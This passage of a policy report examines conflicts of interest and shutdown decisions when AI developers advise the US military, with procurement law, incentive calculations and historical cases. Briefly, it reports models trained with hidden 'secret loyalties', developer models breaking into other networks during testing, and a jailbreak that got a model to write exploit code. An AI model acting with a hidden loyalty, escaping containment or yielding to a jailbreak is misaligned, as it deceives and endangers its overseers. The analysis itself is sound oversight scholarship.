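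The January 2025 proposal comes closer to the developers' situation. Its examples of impaired objectivity include a contractor that reviews its own products for government approval, and one that helps an agency write policies the contractor will later have to follow. Bidders would have to disclose their conflicts, and any mitigation plan would become part of the contract. The agencies estimated that reporting a mitigation plan would take half an hour. That might be enough for a consulting firm with a conflict involving one client, but hardly for a company assessing its own main product.

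The proposal would also exempt contracts for commercial products and subcontracts for commercial products or services. The Pentagon already treats Maven licences as commercial when it applies its pricing rules. If it did the same here, the new rules might cover neither the integrator's licence nor the developer's part of the work. The rules would also let a contracting officer accept the risk of biased advice if the benefits outweigh it and the risk seems manageable. An agency could require a more senior official to approve that decision, but it would not have to.

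None of this has taken effect. The Trump administration began rewriting the entire FAR in 2025, and the interim text in the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul* keeps the conflict rules in subpart 9.5, almost unchanged. The formal proposal of September 18, 2026 makes no substantive change to them either, as the law firm Wiley points out in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The January 2025 plan to move the rules to Part 3, alongside other rules on business ethics, is still pending. In *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), Wiley expected a last group of proposals before the end of the year. Nearly four years after Congress ordered clear definitions of the three conflicts, the text contracting officers use still lacks them.

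### Other transaction agreements

Subpart 9.5 covers procurement contracts, but the four developers' 2025 awards were other transaction agreements (OTs), so similar conflict-of-interest duties apply only if the parties write them into the agreement. The Intercept's account of the released documents describes no such clause, though the government blacked out many passages. The January 2025 proposal would not close this gap, because its list of covered instruments includes contracts and purchase agreements but not OTs. A separate proposal would explain when agencies may use OTs, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). That guidance would help officials choose between an OT and a contract, but would not by itself apply the conflict rules to OTs.

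OTs also weaken enforcement of conflict-of-interest rules. A company that loses an ordinary contract can complain to GAO that the winner had a conflict of interest, and such complaints have produced much of the existing guidance on these conflicts. GAO generally won't hear a protest against an OT award, except on whether the agency was entitled to use an OT. After a successful prototype, the Pentagon can often give the same company a production contract without a new competition, if the original award was competitive. A competitor that suspects the developer of shaping the requirements may then have no good opportunity to object.

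### The personal conflict law

A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars executive branch officers and employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they have a financial interest, and giving advice counts as taking part. The ban also applies if the interest belongs to the official's spouse, minor child or outside employer, or to a company with which the official is discussing a job. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a willful violation.

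The best-known defense case involved Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official who discussed a job at Boeing while she was handling the company's proposal to lease tanker aircraft to the Air Force. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2004 and was sentenced to nine months in prison. Boeing's chief financial officer, who had negotiated the job with her, also went to prison.

Under the same statute, an official who owns shares in a developer should stay out of any decision to suspend that developer's model. The official's superior can grant a written waiver if the holding is too small to matter. The statute also covers special government employees and, generally, reserve officers on duty, which helps explain why members of Detachment 201 must now recuse themselves. It doesn't apply to the engineers whom OpenAI may place with military commands, because they are not government employees.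 The FAR has rules on personal conflicts among contractors' staff, but they mainly cover people who help the government buy goods and services.

The term "particular matter" leaves another gap. Suspending one company's model is clearly a particular matter, but a broad policy that affects a large and varied group is not. An executive in uniform could therefore be barred from discussing a single contract but free to advise on how the whole department should adopt AI, which might benefit their company more.

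### When each side would favor a shutdown

A developer and the government can agree on how likely a system is to fail and still prefer different decisions, because they stand to lose different amounts. Let *p* be the probability of a serious failure over some period, *L* what a party would lose if the failure happened, and *C* what it would lose from a shutdown. The party's expected loss is *p* × *L* if the system keeps running and *C* if it is shut down, so the party should favor shutdown when *p* is greater than *C* divided by *L*.

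In a hypothetical case, shutting down a system would cost the government $20 million in replacement software and extra labor, and a failure would cost it $1 billion. The developer's own losses would be $40 million in revenue from a shutdown and $100 million from a failure.

| Illustrative case | Cost of shutdown | Loss borne after a failure | Favors shutdown above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
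| Developer | $40 million | $100 million | 40% |
| Developer, with an indemnity for half its loss | $40 million | $50 million | 80% |
| Developer, if failure also costs it $300 million in other business | $40 million | $400 million | 10% |
| Developer, if failure also costs it $1.9 billion in other business | $40 million | $2 billion | 2% |

Suppose everyone puts the probability of failure at 10 percent. Keeping the system running would then lose the government $100 million on average, while stopping it would lose $20 million. The developer would lose $10 million on average by keeping it running and $40 million by stopping. If the probability of failure is anywhere between 2 and 40 percent, a developer that recommends keeping the system running is serving its own interest at the government's expense.

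Some recommendations in that range are reasonable, though. If the two parties' losses are separate, a shutdown costs them $60 million together and a failure $1.1 billion, so their joint threshold is about 5.5 percent. Between 2 and 5.5 percent, the developer would be citing a real cost that the government's calculation leaves out. Both calculations also leave out harm to people neither party would compensate, such as foreign civilians, and counting that harm would lower the threshold.

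An indemnity, a promise by one party to bear another's losses, raises the developer's threshold by reducing what it would lose from a failure. If the government agreed to cover $60 million of the $100 million, the developer would lose as much from a shutdown as from a certain failure, and would never have a financial reason to recommend stopping. The government's own threshold would fall slightly because it would pay for more of the damage. An indemnity meant to persuade a company to accept risky work can therefore widen the gap between the company's advice and the government's interest.

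The risk to its reputation gives a developer the opposite incentive, and for a large developer that risk could outweigh everything in the contract. A reputational loss of $1.9 billion would be enough to lower the developer's threshold in the table to the government's. That is about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's reported valuation of more than $900 billion.

But a developer's concern for its reputation protects the government only if people find out who was at fault. If the failure happened on a classified network and the public had a one-in-ten chance of connecting it with the developer, the $1.9 billion would count as only $190 million, and the developer's threshold would be about 14 percent. A shutdown that becomes public can also damage a company's reputation, which adds to the cost of recommending one.

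Officials can use the same reasoning to decide how much weight to give a developer's recommendation. If they already believe that the probability of failure is below 10 percent, a developer with a 40 percent threshold will recommend carrying on whatever its tests show, so they learn nothing from that advice. A recommendation to shut down would be strong evidence, because the company would be arguing against its own interest. Officials will usually learn more from the test results than from the developer's recommendation.

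The calculation assumes that the developer knows the probability, but the developer may not. A company that expects to lose money from bad news has less reason to run the test that would reveal it, so it can sincerely make a confident forecast that is wrong.

### When a developer has reason to overstate a risk

A developer can also be too cautious for its customer. Suppose that a shutdown in the middle of a battle would cost the government the equivalent of $200 million, counting the troops and missions it would put at risk. The government's threshold for withdrawing the system rises to 20 percent, while a developer with $300 million of other business at stake still has a threshold of 10 percent. Between 10 and 20 percent, the developer would want to withdraw a system that the military has good reason to keep. To this extent, Hegseth's complaint about vendors with a veto is reasonable.

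The incentive to exaggerate is greater when the doubtful system belongs to a competitor. A developer loses nothing when a rival's model is shut down and may gain business, so its financial interest favors a shutdown however unlikely a failure is. The FAR's limit on evaluation therefore covers competitors' offers as well as the contractor's own. Under the 2025 contracts, however, developers advise the Pentagon on AI trends and threats in general, so one of them might warn about a whole class of products. A company that keeps its weights secret could tell the Pentagon that openly published models are easy for an enemy to study. The warning might be correct, but it would also hurt Nvidia, Reflection and other suppliers of open models.

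Some warnings about a product can help to sell it. Heidy Khlaaf objects to forecasts of an arms race or of threats to human existence partly because they are "self-beneficial" for the developers. A warning that China is about to overtake the United States gives the Pentagon a reason to buy more AI sooner. A company that calls its model potentially catastrophic is also calling it extremely powerful. Google's promised briefings on adversaries raise the same doubt, since a seller of AI has some reason to make other people's use of it sound alarming.

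Warnings can also lead to rules that a big company can afford to follow more easily than a small one. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win regulation that suited it. The public evidence for this motive is weak, because a calculated warning can use the same words as a sincere one. Anthropic's warning to the Pentagon about autonomous weapons is evidence against the motive, since calling Claude unreliable does not help to sell it.

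Officials who treat all alarming advice as marketing will miss the warnings that matter. They can assess a warning by asking whether somebody else could reproduce the fault it describes, and whether the proposed remedy would go against the developer's interests. A report that version 5 of a system mislabels one kind of truck meets both tests if it includes the images and recommends withdrawing that version. A prediction of national decline unless the Pentagon signs more contracts meets neither test, because it describes no reproducible fault and its remedy would benefit the developer.

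### Khlaaf and Myers West on weakened thresholds

In the threshold calculation, acceptable risk depends on each party's costs. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that developers and their engineers should not decide how much risk the public accepts. They argue that AI companies and allied "AI safety" organizations have taken over this decision and, citing an arms race with China, have set lower standards than the military applies to other dangerous technology.

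Khlaaf and Myers West base their model of how the decision should be made on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the formal study of risk. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should only estimate how often an accident will happen and how many people it will hurt, and representatives of the public should decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, arguing that people already accept risks of that size in ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that he did this work during an arms race and did not use the race as a reason to lower the standard.

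In ordinary safety engineering, engineers have to meet a failure limit set in advance. One common scale, the Safety Integrity Level, rates systems meant to prevent accidents. A level 1 system may fail between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, and a level 4 system at most 0.01 percent. The builder then writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific place.

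Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers use established safety terms without following much of the method behind them. They cite Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which uses a safety case to help set the company's target, although the target is supposed to exist already. Other developers promise to show that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or giving a number. In computer security, "red-teaming" means staging a realistic attack on an organization, but AI companies use the term for trying out prompts to see whether a model produces something harmful. An official who reads "safety case" in a vendor's document may assume that the vendor has met the military's usual standard.

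Khlaaf and Myers West also criticize tests of general ability. Aviation regulators certify a particular design for particular conditions, not vehicles in general. By the same logic, a good score on puzzles is weak evidence of how a model will perform when it helps to choose targets. They also fault the Pentagon. Its Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defense, but it looked at capabilities and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experiments. The Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, had meanwhile warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

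The usual reply is that only the developers know enough to judge these systems, which is also the reason given in the 2025 contracts for consulting them. This is a fair point about forecasting, since nobody outside the company has used a model that is still in training.

The argument is weaker for models that already exist, because how much outsiders can learn about them depends largely on the access the developer allows. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. The teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while a team that could only question the model failed. Developers could give government testers the same access, but the Pentagon would still need people able to use it.

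The reply fails on the question of how much risk is acceptable, because knowing how often a model mislabels a vehicle does not qualify anyone to say how many mistaken strikes are tolerable. This is the strongest part of Khlaaf and Myers West's case, and it holds even if every developer is honest.

Other parts are less convincing. Safety engineers normally begin with a specified use, and a general-purpose model has thousands. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that the military should approve each use separately. This seems right for target selection, but for summarizing routine documents it may take more work than the risk justifies. Their doubts about whether military AI works look dated now that US forces have used Maven on such a scale, though a large number of strikes doesn't show that the targets were correct. Khlaaf has since pointed to disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke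 into other companies' networks during testing, and asked whether such companies are fit to design safeguards. The break-ins are good evidence of poor containment, but the evidence about candor is mixed because the companies disclosed the break-ins themselves.

The largest difficulty for their account is that Hegseth, not a developer, lowered the standard in 2026. His January memo put speed first, while a developer argued for more caution. Letting an appointee of an elected president set the tolerance for risk is closer to Starr's arrangement than letting a company set it. But Starr also wanted officials to take account of public attitudes, and the memo gives no figure for how much failure is acceptable, so the public has little to discuss.

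### The buyer's own conflict

Government officials also have interests of their own, and the conflict laws barely cover these interests. Subpart 9.5 concerns contractors and 18 U.S.C. 208 concerns financial interests, so neither prevents an official from judging a system on which his or her reputation depends. A program manager who has promised a new targeting tool by the summer suffers at once if it is late, but may well be in another job if it fails two years later.

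Such an official may show a preference for reassuring advice without asking anyone to mislead, simply by thanking the vendor that reports steady progress and sending the one that reports a problem back for more evidence. Direct proof of this is hard to find because officials rarely put such a preference in writing. But after Michael's risk memo on Anthropic and the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office, other developers could reasonably conclude that warnings were unwelcome.

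Competition makes the problem worse. If two developers have similar models and one is franker about its model's faults, an official in a hurry will find it easier to buy from the other. The 2025 proposal suggests that the government take advice from several contractors rather than relying on one. This helps when their interests differ, for instance when each has a reason to find faults in the others' products, but it does little when the contractors and the official all want the military to use more AI.

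The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, worries that a developer could train a model with a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency to favor a particular person or organization whenever it has the chance. In military work, such a model might ignore intelligence that incriminated whoever it favored. Executive branch testers have good reason to look for loyalty to a foreign government or to the developer, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president or the executive branch itself. The think tank says that every body now able to evaluate the government's models belongs to that branch.

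A developer could build a model that favors the administration without being ordered to. The executive branch awards contracts, licenses exports of advanced chips, enforces antitrust law and decides which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. Companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. The government's tests could add to this pressure, because a developer that knows its business depends on the result will adjust the model to please the tester. That is useful when the tester wants fewer false labels on drone images, but dangerous if the goal is kinder treatment of the administration.

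The Foundation cites no case of a model with a secret loyalty to US officials, so its argument rests on incentives and on experiments with deliberately altered models. It also accepts that any administration may properly review the models it uses and hold views about how they should behave. It proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, and it expects some developers to welcome one, because a company under pressure to favor an official could reply that an outside tester would probably notice. Without such a tester, a developer that receives an improper request has little reason to report it, since the complaint would go to the same branch of government that decides whether to renew its contract.

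## Who decides to shut a system down, and on whose word

When a deployed system starts to go wrong, someone has to notice a warning sign, work out what it means and recommend a response. Someone with authority then has to make a decision, and someone with access has to carry it out. With a military AI system, these people usually work for different organizations, and those who see a fault first can rarely order a shutdown.

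### From a warning sign to a shutdown

The warning may come from an operator who keeps seeing the same wrong label, an engineer placed with the unit, a tester at the developer's laboratory, or automatic monitoring, if anyone has set it up. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

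The sign is hard to interpret because the evidence is divided. The operator has the image, the integrator has the software logs, and the developer can rerun the model but may not be allowed to see the image. Each can sincerely believe that the fault lies in somebody else's part of the system. The program office has to bring the three together, and it may have little expert help. GAO found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

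Anyone in the chain can recommend a shutdown, so each person may wait for someone else to do it. The operator assumes the company already knows, the program manager has a schedule to keep, and the developer may lose revenue.

Who decides to shut a system down depends on how much of it has to stop. An operator can reject one target, and a commander can tell the staff to ignore one function. The program office or the officials above it decide whether to withdraw a version from every user, and only the defense secretary or the president is likely to exclude a supplier altogether. President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on June 5, 2026, places these decisions inside the government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a chain of command that runs from the people through the president to the warfighter. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal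 (2026), the memorandum also directs agencies to write contracts that stop vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval.

Under such a contract, the developer can recommend a shutdown but cannot impose one. This is sensible for a system that troops are relying on, but it means that a developer that finds a dangerous fault in the middle of the night needs an official who is awake and has the power to approve a stop. No such official read OpenAI's emailed warning to Australia about the Medicare breach.

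Whoever runs the servers or the platform carries out the last step, which can also fail if other software depends on the model or if users find a way to keep it. The process as a whole can be unreliable even if each of its five steps is fairly reliable. If the person responsible for each step has an 80 percent chance of handling a valid warning correctly, regardless of what happened at the other steps, the chance that the warning ends in a shutdown is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent.

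### Stopping part of a system, or stopping at the wrong moment

Officials are more likely to agree to a small shutdown than a large one. They can turn off one function, such as automatic vehicle labels, and keep the map. They can also limit the shutdown to one region or one kind of sensor, return to the previous version, or keep the model's suggestions but require a second source for each.

Most of these choices need a fallback, meaning another way to do the same work, such as an older model, a different supplier's model or people working by hand. A fallback that nobody has practiced may not work when it is needed.

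A shutdown can itself cause deaths. If a targeting system is shut down while aircraft are on their way to a target, the crews may lose the latest information about civilians or friendly troops nearby. Ground forces may not get the support they are waiting for. Staff will also improvise, probably with tools nobody has tested for the purpose. A safer order might stop the system from proposing new targets, have people recheck those already on the list, and leave everything else running until the aircraft return. For a system that shoots down missiles heading for a ship, even a short interruption may be worse than a fairly high error rate. Commanders need to settle these questions before an operation because nobody will have time during one.

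### What Directive 3000.09 requires

*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains the U.S. Department of Defense's main rules on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

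Both kinds must give trained operators clear procedures to "activate and deactivate system functions". A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or request further input from the operator. The department must also be able to disengage or deactivate any weapon that uses AI if it behaves in unintended ways.

The directive requires an off switch and people trained to use it. It does not specify who must order a withdrawal once a weapon is in service, how much evidence is enough, or how soon anyone must respond to a warning. Its closest provision requires the military service that owns the weapon to monitor for changes that call for more testing.

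The directive has most of its effect earlier, through a senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. In this second review, the officials must verify, among other things, that somebody is monitoring for conditions that could cause failures and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly to correct unintended behavior.

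Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review, including all semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. A previously approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms change so substantially that it falls outside the old approval. That could apply to an AI weapon that gets a new model every few months, but officials have considerable discretion over what counts as substantial. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

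Outsiders cannot tell how much the review has prevented. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The department has since disclosed little about specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Weapons can also avoid the review by being classed as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because troops are instructed, under military doctrine, to use them that way.

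AI that only proposes targets faces even lighter rules. The directive's glossary includes "cuing potential targets to operators" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon, provided an operator still decides which targets to engage. Such a weapon must meet the rules on testing and deactivation but does not need the senior review. The directive does not apply at all to systems "that are not weapon systems", so a platform such as Maven, which combines data and suggests targets but carries no weapon, is probably exempt. Maven could still count as a weapon system, because the Pentagon's dictionary includes related equipment in that term and Maven's users can order a strike through it. The public text doesn't settle the question. A model can therefore influence thousands of strikes without being reviewed by the three officials.

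These rules may soon change. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires it to review the text every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. The deadline passed in early September, but the public version still dates from January 2023. In a letter to Hegseth, Arizona Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a quick rewrite could put troops and allies at risk, and asked what the department would do if it shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment.

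The direction of policy gives him some reason to worry. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The department says its current AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If a future system did both, it would meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and would need the senior review unless an exemption applied.

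### Challenger: a warning that changed overnight

The best-documented case of a contractor advising against going ahead took place the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers reconstructed it in a 1986 report. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed them. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments. On January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site in Florida would fall far below freezing overnight. They feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly and let hot gas escape.

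The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson explained the engineers' concerns, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch with the rings colder than 53°F. That was their temperature on the coldest earlier flight, when gas had blown past a seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that the data were inconclusive because gas had also leaked on a much warmer flight. According to testimony, he asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, another Marshall official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

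Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again and stopped when they saw it was having no effect. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without polling the engineers.

Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for booster programs, returned to the call and recommended launching. Marshall asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, would not sign, so Kilminster signed a one-page message in Utah and faxed it. In it, Thiokol conceded that the rings would be 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier flight and that more gas might pass the first seal. But the company called the temperature data inconclusive, relied on a second seal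 as a backup, and dropped the 53°F limit. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Boisjoly told the commission that on this night the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that a launch was unsafe. Lund testified that he and his colleagues had looked for proof that the motor would fail and could not find it. They could not honestly have met that standard, because nobody had fired a booster at such a temperature. The same lack of tests would have been a good reason to wait if NASA had asked for proof of safety.

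Mulloy had a point about the evidence, however. The engineers had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link to temperature. The commission added the flights without damage and found that all four launches below 66°F had suffered ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at that temperature or above. The records already existed, so a better chart that evening might have changed the decision.

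The warning also never reached the top decision-makers. Marshall's managers told a more senior shuttle official that night about rough seas around the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the O-rings. The commission thought a launch would have been "highly unlikely" if the top decision-makers had known all the facts. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Kilminster's signature showed who had approved the launch, but the page he signed did not mention the engineers who disagreed.

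### The 737 MAX: flying on while the evidence came in

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS that could push the nose down repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor. A 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes how Boeing helped to approve its own aircraft. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who stay on the company's payroll while they act for the regulator. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this but did not report it. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of such employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

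Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for an unwanted nose-down movement. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, because officials believed the reminder to pilots made the risk acceptable.

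The estimate of 15 crashes was alarming, but spread over several decades it came to roughly one every two or three years, and officials expected the new software within months, which made waiting look reasonable. The safety of waiting depended on whether pilots would recognize the fault and respond in time, and the 2012 simulator test gave some reason to doubt that they would. The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, came on March 10, 2019, less than five months after the first, and killed 157 people.

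The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the aircraft at that point. One had made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another accident was more than 13 times what the agency's guidelines allowed. An official described it as a 25 percent chance of a crash within 60 days. The estimate never went through management review, because detailed flight data were missing, and senior officials decided to wait for the data.

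China grounded the MAX on March 11, and European regulators followed on March 12. That day, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump to vouch for the aircraft, according to press reports. That evening, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". On March 13, satellite tracking data and wreckage pointed to a link between the two crashes, and the United States grounded the MAX.

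No public evidence proves that Muilenburg's call delayed the grounding, which came a day later. The FAA had already taken the same position as the company. But the call let the company give its view directly to the president, without test results that an engineer could check, while the FAA engineer's estimate stayed inside the agency because it was unfinished. China and Europe considered two similar crashes of a new aircraft enough reason to ground it until someone showed that it was safe. The FAA first wanted evidence that the crashes had a common cause. Its approach protects airlines from groundings based on coincidence, but passengers bear the risk while officials wait for data that may take days to arrive.

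### June 2026: stopping first and examining afterwards

The Commerce Department did the opposite with two commercial models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for cyber defense. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the Fable release several times and that officials had not objected.

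On the night of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had "jailbroken" the new model, getting past its safeguards by wording their requests in a particular way. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) noted that this was odd, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon stood to lose money if the models were withdrawn, which makes its warning more credible, although it also sells its own models.

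At 1 p.m. the next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models* (Demir, 2026). A formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export control law to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

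In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company believed the order rested on the Amazon report, in which Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*.

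Almost everything public about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But other laboratories could repeat its comparison, and the government has not published its own assessment. It is also unclear who recommended the order to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, or whether any government engineer had examined the bypass before he signed.

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on June 26. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards. When the filter stops a request, an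 older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes these promises, none of which describes a fault the company had to fix. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

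A quick temporary stop was defensible. If the bypass had given attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, they could have used it during a week of careful study. But the order named neither the fault nor the test that would end the suspension, so Anthropic had to guess what it was supposed to disprove. The order was also very broad. The eventual remedy was a filter aimed at one technique, with an older model as a fallback. The company might have been able to put a rough version in place much sooner if officials had shown it the evidence and asked for one.

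The legal basis was weak as well. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls export control law a strained fit for a rule about who may use a model. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's objection that no coherent legal standard governs when the government may use such a power. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a fair process set out in a statute.

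### Where the burden of proof should lie

No single rule about the burden of proof would suit all of these decisions, because waiting does much more harm in some cases than in others. Postponing a shuttle launch for a warmer day would have done little harm compared with losing a crew, so the people who wanted to launch should have had to prove that it was safe. If a commander shuts down a working air defense system during an attack as a precaution, people may die as a result. The same commander can usually do without an automatic labeling tool for a night, so the decision about that tool is closer to the shuttle case.

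Hegseth has put more weight on the risk of delay. On September 28, 2026, he signed a memo on approvals for weapons and sensors that defend against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders are to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system, and that anyone who rejects a request must give a signed explanation. Troops without such defenses are exposed every day, so the first instruction is reasonable. The second would be better if approvals also required a signed explanation, because officials who have to sign only refusals will find it easier to approve. The memo does not deal with shutdowns, but if the department applied the same approach to them, it should also ask for a signed reason from anyone who keeps a system running against a recommendation to stop.

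Officials can also settle the burden of proof in advance by agreeing on a trigger for shutdown. They might set a maximum error rate for a function before fielding it. If a sample exceeded that rate, they would turn the function off until somebody showed that it was fit to use again. This lets them choose the limit before anyone has a launch date or an operation to protect. A commander would still need the power to override the trigger in an emergency, and somebody would have to keep taking samples.

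### A worked example

Suppose that a command uses an AI platform to find mobile rocket launchers in drone video. Four nights ago it installed version 8 of the model. Operators have since noticed that version 8 labels some ordinary trucks as launchers in infrared video, which the drones use after dark. An engineer from the developer works alongside them. With the command's senior image analyst, the engineer draws a random sample of past video clips and runs both versions on it. They then write a one-page recommendation:

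| Part | What the recommendation contains |
|---|---|
| Evidence | In 400 infrared clips of ordinary trucks, version 8 labeled 60 as launchers (15 percent). Version 7 labeled 12 (3 percent). Human reviewers rejected 54 of version 8's 60 false labels and passed 6 to the target list. No strike followed. |
| Confidence | High that version 8 is worse at night: its true error rate is probably between 12 and 19 percent. Low about the cause. The integrator's engineer suspects a change in video compression and disagrees that the model is at fault. |
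| Affected functions | Launcher labels in infrared video only. A sample of daylight clips showed no difference. The map, report search and daylight labels can stay on. |
| Fallback | Return to version 7 for infrared video, which takes two hours. Version 7 misses more real launchers: it found 82 of 100 in test footage, against 90 for version 8. |
| Current operations | Recheck by hand every launcher target added at night since the update. Aircraft already on their way wait for that check before they strike. |
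| Deadline | Decision by 3:30 p.m., so that version 7 is running before dark at 6 p.m. If the operations director has not answered by then, the deputy commander decides. |
| Condition for return | Version 8 mislabels no more than 4 percent of trucks in a new sample of 400 infrared clips. |
| Author | The developer's engineer and the command's senior image analyst, both by name. The engineer's employer built both versions and is paid the same for either. |

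The operations director can use these figures to estimate how many ordinary trucks another night would put on the target list. If the drones film about 200 trucks a night, version 8 will mislabel about 30 of them as launchers. Reviewers have been missing one in ten of these errors, so about three trucks would reach the list. That rate is based on only six missed labels, so the real number could be anywhere from one or two to about six. With version 7 and equally careful reviewers, it would be closer to one truck every two nights.

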